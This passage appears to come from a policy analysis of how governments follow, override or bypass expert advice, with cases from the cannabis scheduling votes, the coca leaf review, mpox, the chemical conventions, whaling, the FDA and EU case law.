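| WHO's recommendation | The Commission may accept or refuse it | The Commission takes it into account and may choose another schedule |
| Other considerations | The text mentions none | Economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors |
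| Majority | More than half of the members voting | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Time to request a review | 90 days | 180 days |

The treaties' different majority rules matter as much as their different wording. The 1961 treaty excludes abstentions from the count, but under the 1971 treaty an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, so a proposal can fail even though most members support it.

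Any party to either treaty can ask the Economic and Social Council to review a decision of the Commission, which remains in force during the review. The Council is also a body of governments, and under the 1961 treaty its decision is final. Neither treaty provides for a second group of scientists to review a disputed scientific question. Parties can take a dispute about the 1961 treaty to the International Court of Justice, and Gimenez Corte argues that a decision of the Commission stays valid, however flawed it looks, until the court annuls it.

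The division between questions for experts and questions for governments is also less clear than the word "determinative" suggests. Under the 1971 treaty, WHO assesses the public health and social problem a drug causes, but the Commission also considers social factors. Both bodies can therefore reasonably claim to judge how serious it is when millions of people use a drug that rarely kills anyone.

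### Eight recommendations on cannabis

The 1961 treaty had listed cannabis in both Schedule I and Schedule IV from the beginning, alongside heroin. According to *WHO's first scientific review of medicinal Cannabis* (Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz, 2022), WHO began to review that status in December 2016. The expert committee met in Geneva in November 2018, and its recommendations reached the UN on 28 January 2019.

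The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs took 22 months to vote on WHO's recommendations, a delay its secretariat describes in *Consideration of the notification from the World Health Organization concerning scheduling* (2020). In March 2019 governments agreed to postpone the vote because they wanted more time and WHO had sent the recommendations later than the Commission's procedure required. In March 2020 they postponed it again, until December, to clarify the consequences and WHO's reasoning. Article 3 sets no deadline, so the Commission can leave a recommendation unanswered without rejecting it. During the delay, more than 600 people from over 100 countries took part in three rounds of online meetings, where WHO's experts had to explain their reasoning in more detail than a vote would have required.

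The Commission finally voted on 2 December 2020. The table gives the results from the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the reconvened sixty-third session* (2020). THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, is called dronabinol when used as a medicine. Cannabidiol, also found in the plant, is not intoxicating.

| WHO's recommendation | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
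| Remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, leaving them in Schedule I | 27, 25, 1 | Adopted |
| Add THC to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23, 28, 2 | Rejected |
| Remove THC from Schedule II of the 1971 treaty | No vote | Lapsed, because it depended on the addition of THC to the 1961 treaty |
| Add six chemical relatives of THC to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | No vote | Lapsed for the same reason |
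| Remove those relatives from Schedule I of the 1971 treaty | No vote | Lapsed for the same reason |
| Delete the separate entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 24, 27, 2 | Rejected |
| Add a footnote freeing preparations that are mainly cannabidiol, with at most 0.2 per cent THC, from international control | 6, 43, 4 | Rejected |
| Add certain THC medicines to Schedule III of the 1961 treaty | No separate vote | Rejected automatically with the proposal on THC |

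A drug belongs in Schedule IV only if it is particularly liable to abuse and to produce ill effects, and has no substantial therapeutic advantages that offset those dangers. The expert committee concluded that cannabis did not meet these criteria and should be removed from the schedule. Cannabis does not carry the significant risk of death that heroin and the other Schedule IV drugs do, and some cannabis preparations help patients with pain or epilepsy. The committee acknowledged that robust evidence on medical use was limited. It also thought cannabis less risky than most drugs in Schedule I, but recommended keeping it in that schedule because so many people around the world have problems with it.

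Several governments disputed the science. CND Blog's *CND 63rd Session Reconvened* (2020), an unofficial transcript of the meeting, records Russia saying, on behalf of 29 states, that there was limited evidence to justify any change. Pakistan found the arguments unconvincing. Singapore, which attended without a vote, said that robust evidence of safety and effectiveness was lacking. But its ambassador, Bhatia (2020), said in *Reconvened 63rd Session of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs* that Singapore respected WHO's role under the treaties. Governments evidently thought they could respect that role and still reject WHO's conclusions.

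Other opponents hardly discussed pharmacology. Turkey, Egypt and Kenya feared that people would take the decision to mean cannabis was no longer harmful, and Nigeria feared it would look like a relaxation of international control. Hungary objected to interference in national drug policy. Kazakhstan said cannabis grew on about 140,000 hectares of its territory and that it seized 30 tonnes a year. Several delegations stressed that cannabis was the world's most widely abused drug, and Iran put the number of users at some 192 million. Widespread abuse is relevant to how liable cannabis is to abuse, but Schedule IV requires more than that, and the number of users does not show that cannabis is as dangerous as heroin or has no medical value.

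Supporters generally accepted the committee's reasoning. In its *CND* (2020) explanation of its votes, the American delegation cited Epidiolex, a purified cannabidiol medicine that American regulators had approved in 2018 for two rare childhood seizure disorders. Because a cannabis preparation now had an established medical use, the plant no longer met the criterion for Schedule IV. Germany, speaking for most of the European Union, hoped the change would allow more research.

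The vote would have been tied if one supporter had changed sides. Kenya argued that overturning the 1961 arrangement should have required a two-thirds majority, but the chair had already confirmed that a simple majority was enough. Under the 1971 treaty's rule, the recommendation would have fallen nine votes short.

Removing cannabis from Schedule IV had a modest practical effect. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, and UNODC (2020) emphasised that all of that schedule's controls still applied. Many opponents announced that they would keep their stricter laws, as the treaty permits. The United States expected research to benefit most, since the Schedule IV label might have deterred some scientists from studying the drug.

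The committee's case for moving THC to the 1961 treaty was partly scientific. Illicit products such as butane hash oil contained up to 90 per cent THC and were at least as harmful as cannabis, so the committee thought THC and cannabis belonged in the same schedule, as cocaine and coca leaf already did. But the committee also argued that putting both under one treaty would make the controls much easier for governments to apply. Here the experts were making an administrative argument, of the kind that the 1971 treaty reserves for the Commission.

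The vote on THC split governments differently from the vote on Schedule IV. Canada, El Salvador, India, Mexico, the United States and Uruguay had supported the experts on Schedule IV but opposed them on THC, while Afghanistan, Hungary and Peru did the opposite. El Salvador cited the THC proposal's complexity and a lack of evidence. Germany said the proposal would simplify matters without changing the level of control. Governments therefore judged the proposals separately, and general trust or distrust of WHO does not explain the results.

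Even a majority in favour of moving THC from the 1971 treaty to the 1961 treaty might not have been enough. The Commission had agreed that a vote to add THC to the 1961 treaty would count as a rejection if the vote to remove it from the 1971 treaty then failed, so that it would not end up under both. Removal needed 36 votes, so 18 members could have blocked the transfer by opposing it, abstaining or staying away.

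The dispute over deleting the separate entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures was mostly about legal drafting, and pharmacologists cannot settle which reading of the treaty is correct. According to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Draft report* (2020), WHO explained that the entry was unnecessary because the treaty's definition of a "preparation" already covered every cannabis extract. The European governments agreed that deleting it would not change controls or reporting duties. Peru, where patients take medical cannabis as extracts and tinctures, feared that the deletion would let traffickers escape control and prosecution.

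**Cannabidiol.** The footnote lost by the widest margin, although its scientific basis was probably the strongest. The expert committee had found that cannabidiol had no potential for abuse or dependence. The approved epilepsy medicine contained at most 0.15 per cent THC, but the committee proposed a limit of 0.2 per cent because laboratories in some countries might struggle to measure 0.15 per cent accurately.

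The United States voted against the footnote but said, "We do not dispute the scientific basis for the recommendation." It objected that the footnote would create a new category of uncontrolled preparations and so amend the treaty without following the amendment procedure. It also considered the footnote unnecessary, because a substance is outside the treaties unless a schedule includes it. Britain said the proposal conflicted with its own legislation and that 0.2 per cent was the wrong limit. Canada voted in favour but advised WHO to reword the recommendation. Some opponents did have concerns about the evidence or the risks. El Salvador again cited a lack of science, and Kenya thought the footnote would encourage recreational use.

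Britain and Canada might have won wider support for a different limit or different wording, but the Commission voted only on WHO's text. Earlier that year, WHO itself had clarified the wording of its recommendation on THC medicines. This practice supports reading Article 3 to mean that the Commission may accept or reject a recommendation but not rewrite it. It also shows the drawback of such a rule, since governments that agreed with the experts on the science rejected a proposal they might have accepted with changes.

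WHO recommended Schedule III for pharmaceutical products from which nobody could readily recover THC in a quantity that would endanger public health. This was the proposal closest to an ordinary exemption, but the Commission never voted on it separately. It had decided beforehand to treat the proposal as rejected if the one on THC itself failed, because the medicines might otherwise have come under both treaties. The THC proposal did fail, so the medicines stayed under stricter controls without anyone having to refute the finding that they were hard to abuse.

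### An earlier refusal on dronabinol

None of the four roll-call votes tested the determinative clause, because all four concerned the 1961 treaty. The proposals to remove THC and related substances from the 1971 treaty lapsed before anyone could vote on them.

After a WHO review in 1990, the Commission moved dronabinol from Schedule I to Schedule II of the 1971 treaty (Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz, 2022, *U.n. Cannabis scheduling vote*). The expert committee later recommended Schedule III, which would have relaxed the controls further. The Commission did not adopt that recommendation, even though the committee's assessment was determinative on the science.

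The secretariat's account of this refusal gives neither the vote nor the reasons. Governments may have cited trafficking or the message that lighter controls would send, which the treaty allows them to consider. They may also have relied on doubts about WHO's pharmacology, which the treaty does not allow. Most of them may even have agreed with the experts, because the proposal could have won a majority but fallen short of the required two-thirds.

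### Coca leaf: when the experts recommend no change

Reformers wanted governments to follow the experts on cannabis, but they blamed the experts on coca leaf. People in the Andes have long chewed the leaf and drunk it as tea, and it is also the raw material for cocaine. It is in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty. In October 2025 the expert committee completed its first critical review of coca in more than 30 years and recommended leaving it there.

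The committee found that chewing coca leaf and drinking it as tea did not appear to pose significant risks to public health, and it recognised the leaf's cultural importance to Indigenous peoples. WHO said the controls should stay because the cocaine market was growing fast, farmers were planting more coca, and converting the leaf into cocaine was easy and profitable. The committee concluded that Schedule I was still necessary to reduce the risks of illicit production and that countries could continue to protect traditional uses through their own laws.

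At the Commission's meeting in March 2026, a speaker for a coalition of Latin American civil-society groups criticised the committee for taking too little account of traditional users and of the literature on their practices. The speaker also disputed the claim about conversion, saying that making cocaine requires large quantities of leaf, chemicals and specialist knowledge that only criminal organisations possess, and that rescheduling the leaf would not make the trade more profitable. The coalition accused the committee of circular reasoning for noting the lack of evidence for the leaf's nutritional value when, the coalition said, strict controls prevented scientists from gathering it.

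The argument about conversion is weaker. If criminal organisations have mastered the process, it matters little that ordinary farmers have not, and a growing market suggests the business is profitable. The complaint about research is harder to dismiss. The United States had made a similar point about cannabis, and WHO itself called for more studies of coca's long-term effects and possible medical uses.

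The committee's main conclusion was also not really a medical finding, because whether Schedule I status for the leaf reduces the supply of cocaine depends on policing, farming and smuggling. Cocaine would remain in Schedule I whatever happened to the leaf, and the cocaine market had expanded while the leaf was under full control. The committee may still be right, since the market might have grown faster without the controls, but expertise in pharmacology does not give it special authority on that point.

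WHO had proposed no change, so governments on the Commission had nothing to vote on. WHO later wrote that the Commission had "confirmed" the conclusion, although the Commission had made no decision. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by a network of drug-policy campaigners, observed that most delegations avoided sensitive questions at the session and left civil society to raise the coca decision.

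The 1961 treaty therefore gives the experts much more power to prevent a change than to bring one about. Governments can refuse a WHO recommendation to relax the controls on a drug, but they cannot relax them if WHO recommends keeping the drug in its current schedule, because the Commission may amend the schedules only in accordance with WHO's recommendation. They would have to amend the treaty instead, as Bolivia proposed in 2009 for the provisions on coca.

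Governments that want stricter controls also turn to WHO first. At the same meeting in March 2026, Kenya urged WHO to evaluate the painkiller tramadol and to continue discussions on the anaesthetic ketamine, which Kenya said people were increasingly misusing. Tighter control could make both medicines harder for patients to obtain.

### What "determinative" has changed

The word "determinative" has influenced how governments talk more than how they vote. It appears only in the 1971 treaty, but Canada applied it to WHO's assessments when explaining its votes under the 1961 treaty, and UNODC uses it for WHO's assessments of psychoactive substances in general. The United States likewise said the Commission had spent two years weighing social, economic, administrative and legal factors, the factors listed in the 1971 treaty. Governments seem to have merged the two treaties' rules into one custom,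 in which WHO provides the science and the Commission considers everything else.

This custom may have encouraged some delegations to limit their objections to law and policy. The American statement on cannabidiol is the clearest example, but it is weak evidence that the custom caused the restraint. American regulators had already approved a cannabidiol medicine, so the delegation would have found it awkward to dispute the science even without the custom. Governments that doubted the evidence, as Russia and its 28 partners did about cannabis, said so openly and voted accordingly.

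Even when the determinative clause applies, it is difficult to enforce. Members of the Commission do not have to explain their votes, and they may vote the same way for different reasons. A delegation that distrusts WHO's pharmacology can cite the burden on its customs officers instead. The Economic and Social Council could in principle reverse a decision that rested on rejecting WHO's scientific findings, but it is also a political body and would first have to work out why 53 governments voted as they did.

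The known outcomes depended more on procedure. Cannabis left Schedule IV because a simple majority was enough, the proposal on THC medicines failed because the proposals were linked, and the Commission did not vote on coca leaf because it needed a WHO recommendation first. The word "determinative" could constrain a vote only if the treaty required governments to give reasons and let someone else judge whether those reasons contradicted the science.

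## Overrides: what counts as one and when they happen

Governments clearly overrode WHO's recommendation on cannabidiol when they voted 43 to 6 against it. Other cases are harder to classify. Governments sometimes decide before their experts have reported, or put a decision off for years. Experts may disagree among themselves, or limit their advice to what they expect governments to accept. Any estimate of how often governments depart from expert advice depends on which of these cases it includes.

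### A divided panel

In July 2022 WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the spread of mpox, then known as monkeypox, a public health emergency of international concern. Such a declaration is a formal alarm rather than an exemption, but experts and decision-makers divide the work much as they do in exemption decisions. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, a committee of experts advises and the Director-General decides. In June Tedros had followed the committee's advice not to declare an emergency, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022).

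Tedros overrode the committee only if the majority's view counted as its advice. According to the official report of the meeting (WHO, 2022), the members could not reach a consensus on what to advise. The report gives no vote count and sets out both camps' arguments without presenting either as the committee's position. On this account, the committee gave no advice for Tedros to override. This is the better reading, because a panel's advice is whatever the panel adopts under its own rules. A treaty that made expert findings binding would have to state those rules in advance. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether a nine-to-six split produced a binding finding.

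The regulations define an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may require a coordinated response. Supporters of a declaration thought mpox met all three conditions. WHO had counted 14,533 cases in 72 countries by 20 July, and the members did not fully understand how the virus was spreading. Opponents said that the illness was usually mild, that 12 countries had most of the cases, and that case numbers were levelling off in some of those countries.

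Opponents also argued that a declaration would do harm. It might stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and it might create public demand for vaccines that health services needed to use carefully. Supporters thought governments should deal with stigma directly rather than let it deter them from declaring an emergency. The definition of an emergency mentions neither stigma nor vaccine demand, so Tedros could have agreed with the opponents about how the disease was behaving and still declared the emergency.

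### No advice, or no decision

A decision-maker can also act without hearing the experts. *Mowi Poland v European Commission* (Richie, 2026) describes a case about how long businesses may hold chilled fish before processing it. The European Commission set a binding limit of 96 hours without first consulting the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), although the law required it to. The EU's General Court annulled that part of the regulation.

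The Commission had bypassed EFSA rather than overridden it, because it had never requested an opinion that it could contradict. A bypass can weaken experts more than an override does, because it leaves no published advice against which to judge the decision. It also distorts statistics on overrides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults outside advisory committees on some new medicines. Between 2011 and 2021, the share of drugs that it sent to a committee before approval fell from 59 to 6 per cent, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022). This gave the FDA fewer chances to override a committee but did not make it more deferential.

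Sometimes decision-makers have no time to consult experts. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a case about a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's Court of First Instance held that EU institutions could withdraw such a product without an opinion from the relevant scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances, and only with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

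It is also hard to say whether a postponed decision counts as an override. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires that an importing country receive information about a listed chemical and have the chance to refuse it, but does not ban the chemical. A Chemical Review Committee recommends chemicals for the list, and the parties normally add them by consensus. The parties have agreed that chrysotile asbestos and certain formulations of the weedkiller paraquat meet all the criteria, but they have never agreed to list them. In 2025 they listed two pesticides and put off decisions on eight other chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025).

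Governments that delay a vote to get more information are not overriding the experts, and the 22-month delay over cannabis ended in a decision. Deferral amounts to refusal in a case like asbestos, where the Rotterdam parties accept that it meets the criteria and have no scientific question left to ask. Each time they defer the decision, exporters can keep selling asbestos without the treaty's consent procedure, which is the result the objecting countries want. Delay has the opposite effect on a request for an exemption from a ban, because the ban continues while the applicant waits.

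### Advice that bends in advance

Suppose a committee believes that 60 tonnes of a banned pesticide are justified but expects governments to grant 100 tonnes whatever it recommends. Hoping to keep some influence, it recommends 90 tonnes, and governments grant that amount. Governments have formally followed the advice, but the applicant has received 50% more than the committee thought justified.

Comparing recommendations with decisions could not reveal this. The committee's drafts, dissenting statements, treatment of similar requests and any change in the test it applied would be more useful. *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012), a study of how courts review decisions based on science, gives an example of such a change. EFSA had supported a genetically modified potato because it thought the plant very unlikely to spread antibiotic resistance to people, and because it considered the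 antibiotics concerned unimportant in medicine. When WHO then classed those antibiotics as very important, EFSA kept its favourable opinion and argued that either reason was enough on its own.

EFSA may have been right, since the drugs' importance matters less if resistance is very unlikely to spread. But it made this argument only after one of its two reasons had failed. Five member states challenged the potato's approval in court. The pressure Paskalev describes was on EFSA to withdraw its support, so EFSA was not softening its advice to please governments. The case still shows that a panel can keep its conclusion while quietly changing the standard behind it.

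### Laxer than the advice: the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 aims to eliminate persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down very slowly and accumulate in living things. When the parties list a chemical for elimination, they can exempt particular uses for a limited time. Before they decide, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee examines the chemical, looks for alternatives for every use it can identify, and recommends which exemptions to allow.

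In Geneva in 2025, governments asked for many exemptions that the committee had not recommended. For chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, delegates first ruled out a general exemption for farming and then worked through requests for particular crops and pests. The final list covers specific combinations of crops and pests, along with locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and borers and termites in the foundations of buildings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the committee had not considered many of the requests necessary. One delegate complained that they "bypassed rigorous review".

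Many governments replied that their food supply was at stake and that nobody had proved the alternatives effective in their own conditions. The second point is a factual claim that the committee could have examined if governments had raised it during the review. The parties overrode the committee when they granted an exemption it had considered and found unnecessary, and bypassed it when they granted one for a use that a government first mentioned in Geneva. Binding findings would prevent overrides, but preventing bypasses would require a rule against late requests.

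The parties also listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals that make plastics flexible and durable. They reopened both the committee's definition of the group and the exemptions, and allowed uses ranging from conveyor belts in coal mines to paint for ammunition, some until as late as 2041. The talks ran well into the second week, when many delegations' specialists had already gone home and only a few of the remaining delegates fully understood the chemistry. The European Union (EU) asked the parties not to add exemptions in this way in future, although an observer recalled that the EU had also sought some for defence uses.

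The third dispute concerned UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light. During the committee's review, the airline industry said it was already replacing UV-328 in sealing tape and adhesives. The committee therefore expected the industry to have switched before a ban took effect and recommended no exemption for these uses. In 2023 the parties agreed to eliminate the chemical. The industry then found UV-328 in products used in nearly 4,000 aircraft due for delivery to more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained only 8 or 9 grams, and all of them together less than 36 kilograms, but a country could have broken the treaty by accepting delivery. Several countries had already opted out of the ban.

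In 2025 the parties reopened a listing for the first time, to add an exemption that Ethiopia had proposed. It covers use in aircraft but not production, and it expires by the end of 2030. Countries that rely on it must report every year, and the committee will assess their reports. The parties also urged one another not to add exemptions this way again, because they feared that companies would ignore the committee's reviews and lobby governments later.

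The UV-328 decision counts as an override because the parties granted an exemption that the committee had not recommended. But they did not dispute the committee's judgement of the chemical or its substitutes. The committee had relied on a statement from industry that turned out to be false, and it might well have recommended the exemption had it known the facts. The chlorpyrifos exemptions challenged the experts more seriously, although the UV-328 decision drew more attention as a precedent.

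### Stricter than the advice: whaling in Greenland

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments, maintains a moratorium on commercial whaling but allows some indigenous communities to hunt whales for subsistence. Its Scientific Committee advises on whether proposed catches are sustainable. Governments that want quotas describe their communities' cultural, nutritional and subsistence needs, and the Commission sets catch limits based on both sustainability and need, as the IWC explained in 2012. A quota requires a three-fourths majority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 October 2016* (2016).

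In 2012 Denmark asked the Commission to increase Greenland's quota. The UK government's *UK Commissioner's Report* (2012) records that the scientists complained again about the poor data they received from Greenland but agreed that the catches were likely to be sustainable. Several countries objected on other grounds. Investigators had found whale meat in Greenland's supermarkets and on the menus of restaurants that served tourists, which made the hunt look partly commercial and cast doubt on whether Greenlanders needed more whales. Other EU members urged Denmark to ask for less. Denmark refused and called a vote, which it lost 34 to 25, with three abstentions, according to the environmental campaign group EIA.

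Greenland was left with no quota, which most opponents of Denmark's proposal probably did not want. EIA thought the EU countries would have supported a compromise, possibly even one above the previous quota. Because Denmark would not amend its proposal, they had to choose between the full increase and no quota.

The Commission could accept all of its scientists' findings and still refuse the Greenland hunt, although commentators could easily present the refusal as governments rejecting science. The scientists had said only that the whale populations could probably withstand the hunt. Nobody had asked them how much meat Greenlanders needed or whether restaurants should sell it. The refusal overrode the scientists only if "sustainable" means "should be allowed", and the IWC's procedure treats these as separate questions.

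Arguments about need can still serve as a pretext. The Commission had earlier refused Greenland ten humpback whales for much the same reasons, and Earthdive's *Greenland denied on whale catch* reported that an official from Greenland's fisheries ministry accused opponents of looking for "new excuses". In 2012 the Commission approved a joint request from the United States, Russia and St Vincent and the Grenadines by 48 votes to 10, even though some members thought the St Vincent hunt was commercialised and its data poor. Britain complained that combining the requests prevented members from judging each on its merits, but voted in favour after St Vincent promised better data. The three countries wanted only to keep their existing quotas, while Greenland wanted more, so the comparison does not prove that the Commission applied a double standard.

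The EU supported Greenland at the Commission's next meeting and the quota passed, but the dispute over need continued. The South China Morning Post's *IWC gives indigenous Greenlanders go-ahead to kill hundreds of whales* cites a campaign group's argument that Greenland claimed to need about 800 tonnes of whale meat a year, although studies estimated consumption at closer to 500. Nutritionists and economists could investigate such a gap, but the IWC relies on the applicants' own statements.

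### How often it happens

The FDA's advisory committees vote in public on American medicines, but the agency is free to decide otherwise. Audrey Zhang and colleagues examined 376 committee votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA took the recommended action 78 per cent of the time, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*. That implies about 83 disagreements in eight years. Zhang said people usually quoted an agreement rate above 90 per cent.

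*When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes research that found the FDA more cautious overall than its advisory committees. Most people have heard only of disagreements in which the FDA approved a drug against advice. In 2016 it approved the first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, over a committee's objections, and it later did the same with aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

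The controversy over aducanumab led C. Joseph Ross Daval, then a researcher at Harvard, to ask how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug after its advisory committee votes against it. Daval told a meeting covered by AJMC (2024) that this happened about once a year from 2010 to 2021. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval and colleagues studied the same period and found that the agency usually followed votes in favour of a drug, as Craven (2023) reported in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*.

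That finding seems to conflict with the view that the FDA is more cautious than its advisers, but the studies cover different years, and the result also depends on what counts as disagreement. If the FDA asks for another trial after a favourable vote and approves the drug two years later, researchers could differ on whether to count that as a disagreement.

None of these figures is about exemptions, and the 78 per cent figure should not be taken as the rate at which governments follow treaty panels. The FDA also employs its own scientists, so when it rejects a committee's advice, one group of experts may be disagreeing with another.

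The FDA research is most useful as a warning against generalizing from famous cases. News reports alone would suggest that the agency departs from advice mainly by approving doubtful drugs. The treaty cases carry the same risk. Delegates spent days on UV-328 because the parties had never reopened a listing, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes never overturning experts' recommendations as a point of pride for the Stockholm Convention. Tedros made news partly because he had typically endorsed his committees' advice, as Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency* pointed out. Such cases help explain why overrides happen, but they are a poor guide to how often overrides happen.

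### Why decision-makers depart from advice

People commonly blame overrides on powerful interests, on voting rules that let a few countries block a decision, on weak evidence, or on concerns outside the experts' mandate. The table compares these explanations with the cases above.

| Case | Powerful interest | Blocking by a minority | Weak or disputed evidence | Concerns outside the experts' task |
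|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorpyrifos and chlorinated paraffins, 2025 | Farming, construction and defence | Possibly, since objectors could delay a listing | Partly, on whether substitutes work locally | Food security and defence |
| UV-328, 2025 | Airlines and countries awaiting aircraft | Not clear | The experts had relied on a false statement | Keeping countries within the treaty |
| Rotterdam deferrals | Mostly countries that produce the chemicals | Yes | Not for asbestos or paraquat | Effects on trade |
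| Greenland, 2012 | None behind the refusal | No, most votes were against | Poor data, but members accepted the finding | Need and commercial sale |
| Mpox, 2022 | None evident | No | Yes | Stigma and vaccine demand |

Powerful interests help to explain why some decisions are more lenient than the experts advised, including the parties' decision to allow American growers 23 per cent more methyl bromide for 2008 than recommended. A ban imposes large, immediate costs on a few industries, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. Such interests do not explain why the IWC turned down Greenland, or why Tedros sided with the minority of his committee.

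Under a consensus rule, one country can block any change to the existing arrangement. In the Rotterdam Convention, that arrangement is trade without the consent procedure, so the rule favours exporters. Under the Stockholm Convention, a government can offer to drop its objection to a new listing in return for an exemption, which may explain some of the 2025 exemptions. Once a ban is in force, however, one country can block any new exemption from it. Drafters who worry about lax exemptions could therefore limit them a good deal through the voting rule alone, whether expert findings are binding or advisory.

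Weak evidence gives decision-makers room to disagree with experts, but it rarely seems to be their motive. It was central only in the mpox case, and even there the members argued at length about stigma. Every case in the table involved concerns outside the experts' task, partly because governments can always find such a concern when they want one. Its presence therefore does not prove that it drove the decision. In Greenland's case, however, such a concern was an official part of the procedure, and a binding finding on sustainability would not have changed the result.

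### The duty to give reasons

Decision-makers might depart from advice less often, or at least more carefully, if they had to explain why. Of the arrangements described here, the European Union's has the strictest duty to explain. That duty comes from a dispute over virginiamycin, an antibiotic that European farmers had fed to pigs and poultry for about 30 years to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people, making related medicines less effective.

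Denmark banned the additive virginiamycin, and the European Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition to assess the Danish evidence. In July 1998 the committee concluded that the evidence did not justify the ban. The Commission proposed an EU-wide ban anyway, and in December the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it. Pfizer, which made the additive, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the measure.

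In September 2002 the court upheld the ban and set out what an institution must do when it disregards a scientific opinion. Under paragraph 199 of *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), which Paskalev quotes, the institution must give "specific reasons for its findings by comparison with those made in the opinion" and explain why it is disregarding the opinion. The explanation must be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. A government therefore cannot answer a study of antibiotic resistance by pointing to public anxiety. It may rely on parts of the committee's analysis and reject others, but it needs other scientific evidence of similar quality, which the court found the Council had.

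The judges refused to make the committee's opinion binding. They held that its members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". In the Alpharma case, decided on the same day, the Court of First Instance confirmed that political institutions determine how much risk society should accept. They may act before the evidence is conclusive, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Judges may intervene only if an institution makes a manifest error, misuses its powers or clearly exceeds its discretion.

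The EU's rule resembles the one in the 1971 drug treaty, under which WHO settles the science and governments weigh everything else. It is looser in that EU institutions may dispute the science if they have good enough evidence. But it is easier to enforce, because the institutions must publish their reasons and a court can compare those reasons with the experts' opinion.

Legal scholars disagree about how much the duty restrains institutions. Paskalev reports that Joseph Corkin thought the court's standard was so low that institutions could usually protect their decisions from review. Damian Chalmers thought the burden of proof was too heavy, and Elizabeth Fisher worried that it would stop authorities from reacting to unexpected dangers. Paskalev argues that the court left institutions a wide choice of outcomes but made their choice so hard to justify that they effectively stopped departing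 from advice. The EU also created more expert agencies, whose thorough opinions left the Commission with few rival sources to cite.

Paskalev's own later example suggests that this overstates the change. In the Gowan case, decided in 2010, the Commission had restricted a pesticide more tightly than its experts advised. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the restrictions after a far more superficial review than the one in Pfizer. One commentator complained that institutions now had to give reasons, but that those reasons didn't have to be persuasive.

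More recently, the Commission departed from advice by being more lenient. In 2021 it renewed approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. According to *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, by the campaign group PAN Europe, EFSA had found no safe use under realistic conditions. The Commission relied on precautions meant to cut spray drift by 99 per cent. PAN Europe challenged the renewal and lost in the General Court in 2024, but won on appeal. By its account, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must explain in detail why it renews a substance despite critical concerns from EFSA, and cannot rely on safeguards not shown to be realistic.

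The cases suggest that the duty changes what institutions write more reliably than what they decide, and that much depends on how closely judges read the reasons. The duty may also restrain lax decisions more than strict ones. The precautionary principle allows an institution to act before a danger is certain, so it can be invoked to defend a ban based on incomplete evidence, but no equivalent principle supports permitting something the institution's experts consider unsafe.

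Even a successful challenge takes time. The appeal ruling on cypermethrin came more than three years after the renewal. It annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider and required a fresh review, but did not withdraw the approval. Most treaty bodies have no court that routinely hears such challenges. The Stockholm parties chose to give reasons for the UV-328 exemption, describing the situation as extraordinary and the quantities as low, but no judge had to accept those reasons before the exemption took effect.

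## Findings that bind: sport, seabed limits, sanctions and smallpox research

In the Pfizer case, European judges refused to make scientists' opinions binding on political institutions. Elsewhere, governments have chosen to let experts decide, at least on individual cases. Physicians grant medical exemptions in sport without a government vote. At the United Nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO), some expert conclusions take effect unless governments unite to stop them. But governments keep other powers in all of these arrangements, and the United States has used one to shut down the WTO's appeals court.

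| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts | What they assess | Who can stop or reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exemptions in sport | Anti-doping agencies, sports federations and event organisers | Whether an athlete may use a prohibited medicine | Other physicians, appeal bodies or arbitrators |
| Limits of the continental shelf | Member states of the law of the sea convention | Where a country's seabed rights end | The country itself, by not accepting the recommendation |
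| UN terrorism sanctions | The UN Secretary-General | Whether a name should come off the list | A unanimous committee of governments, or the Security Council |
| WTO disputes | The governments in dispute, or the WTO's Director-General if they cannot agree | Whether a trade measure breaks WTO rules | All members by consensus, or an appeal |
| Smallpox research | WHO | Which projects may use live virus | WHO, or the World Health Assembly by ending the research |

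### Physicians who grant exemptions

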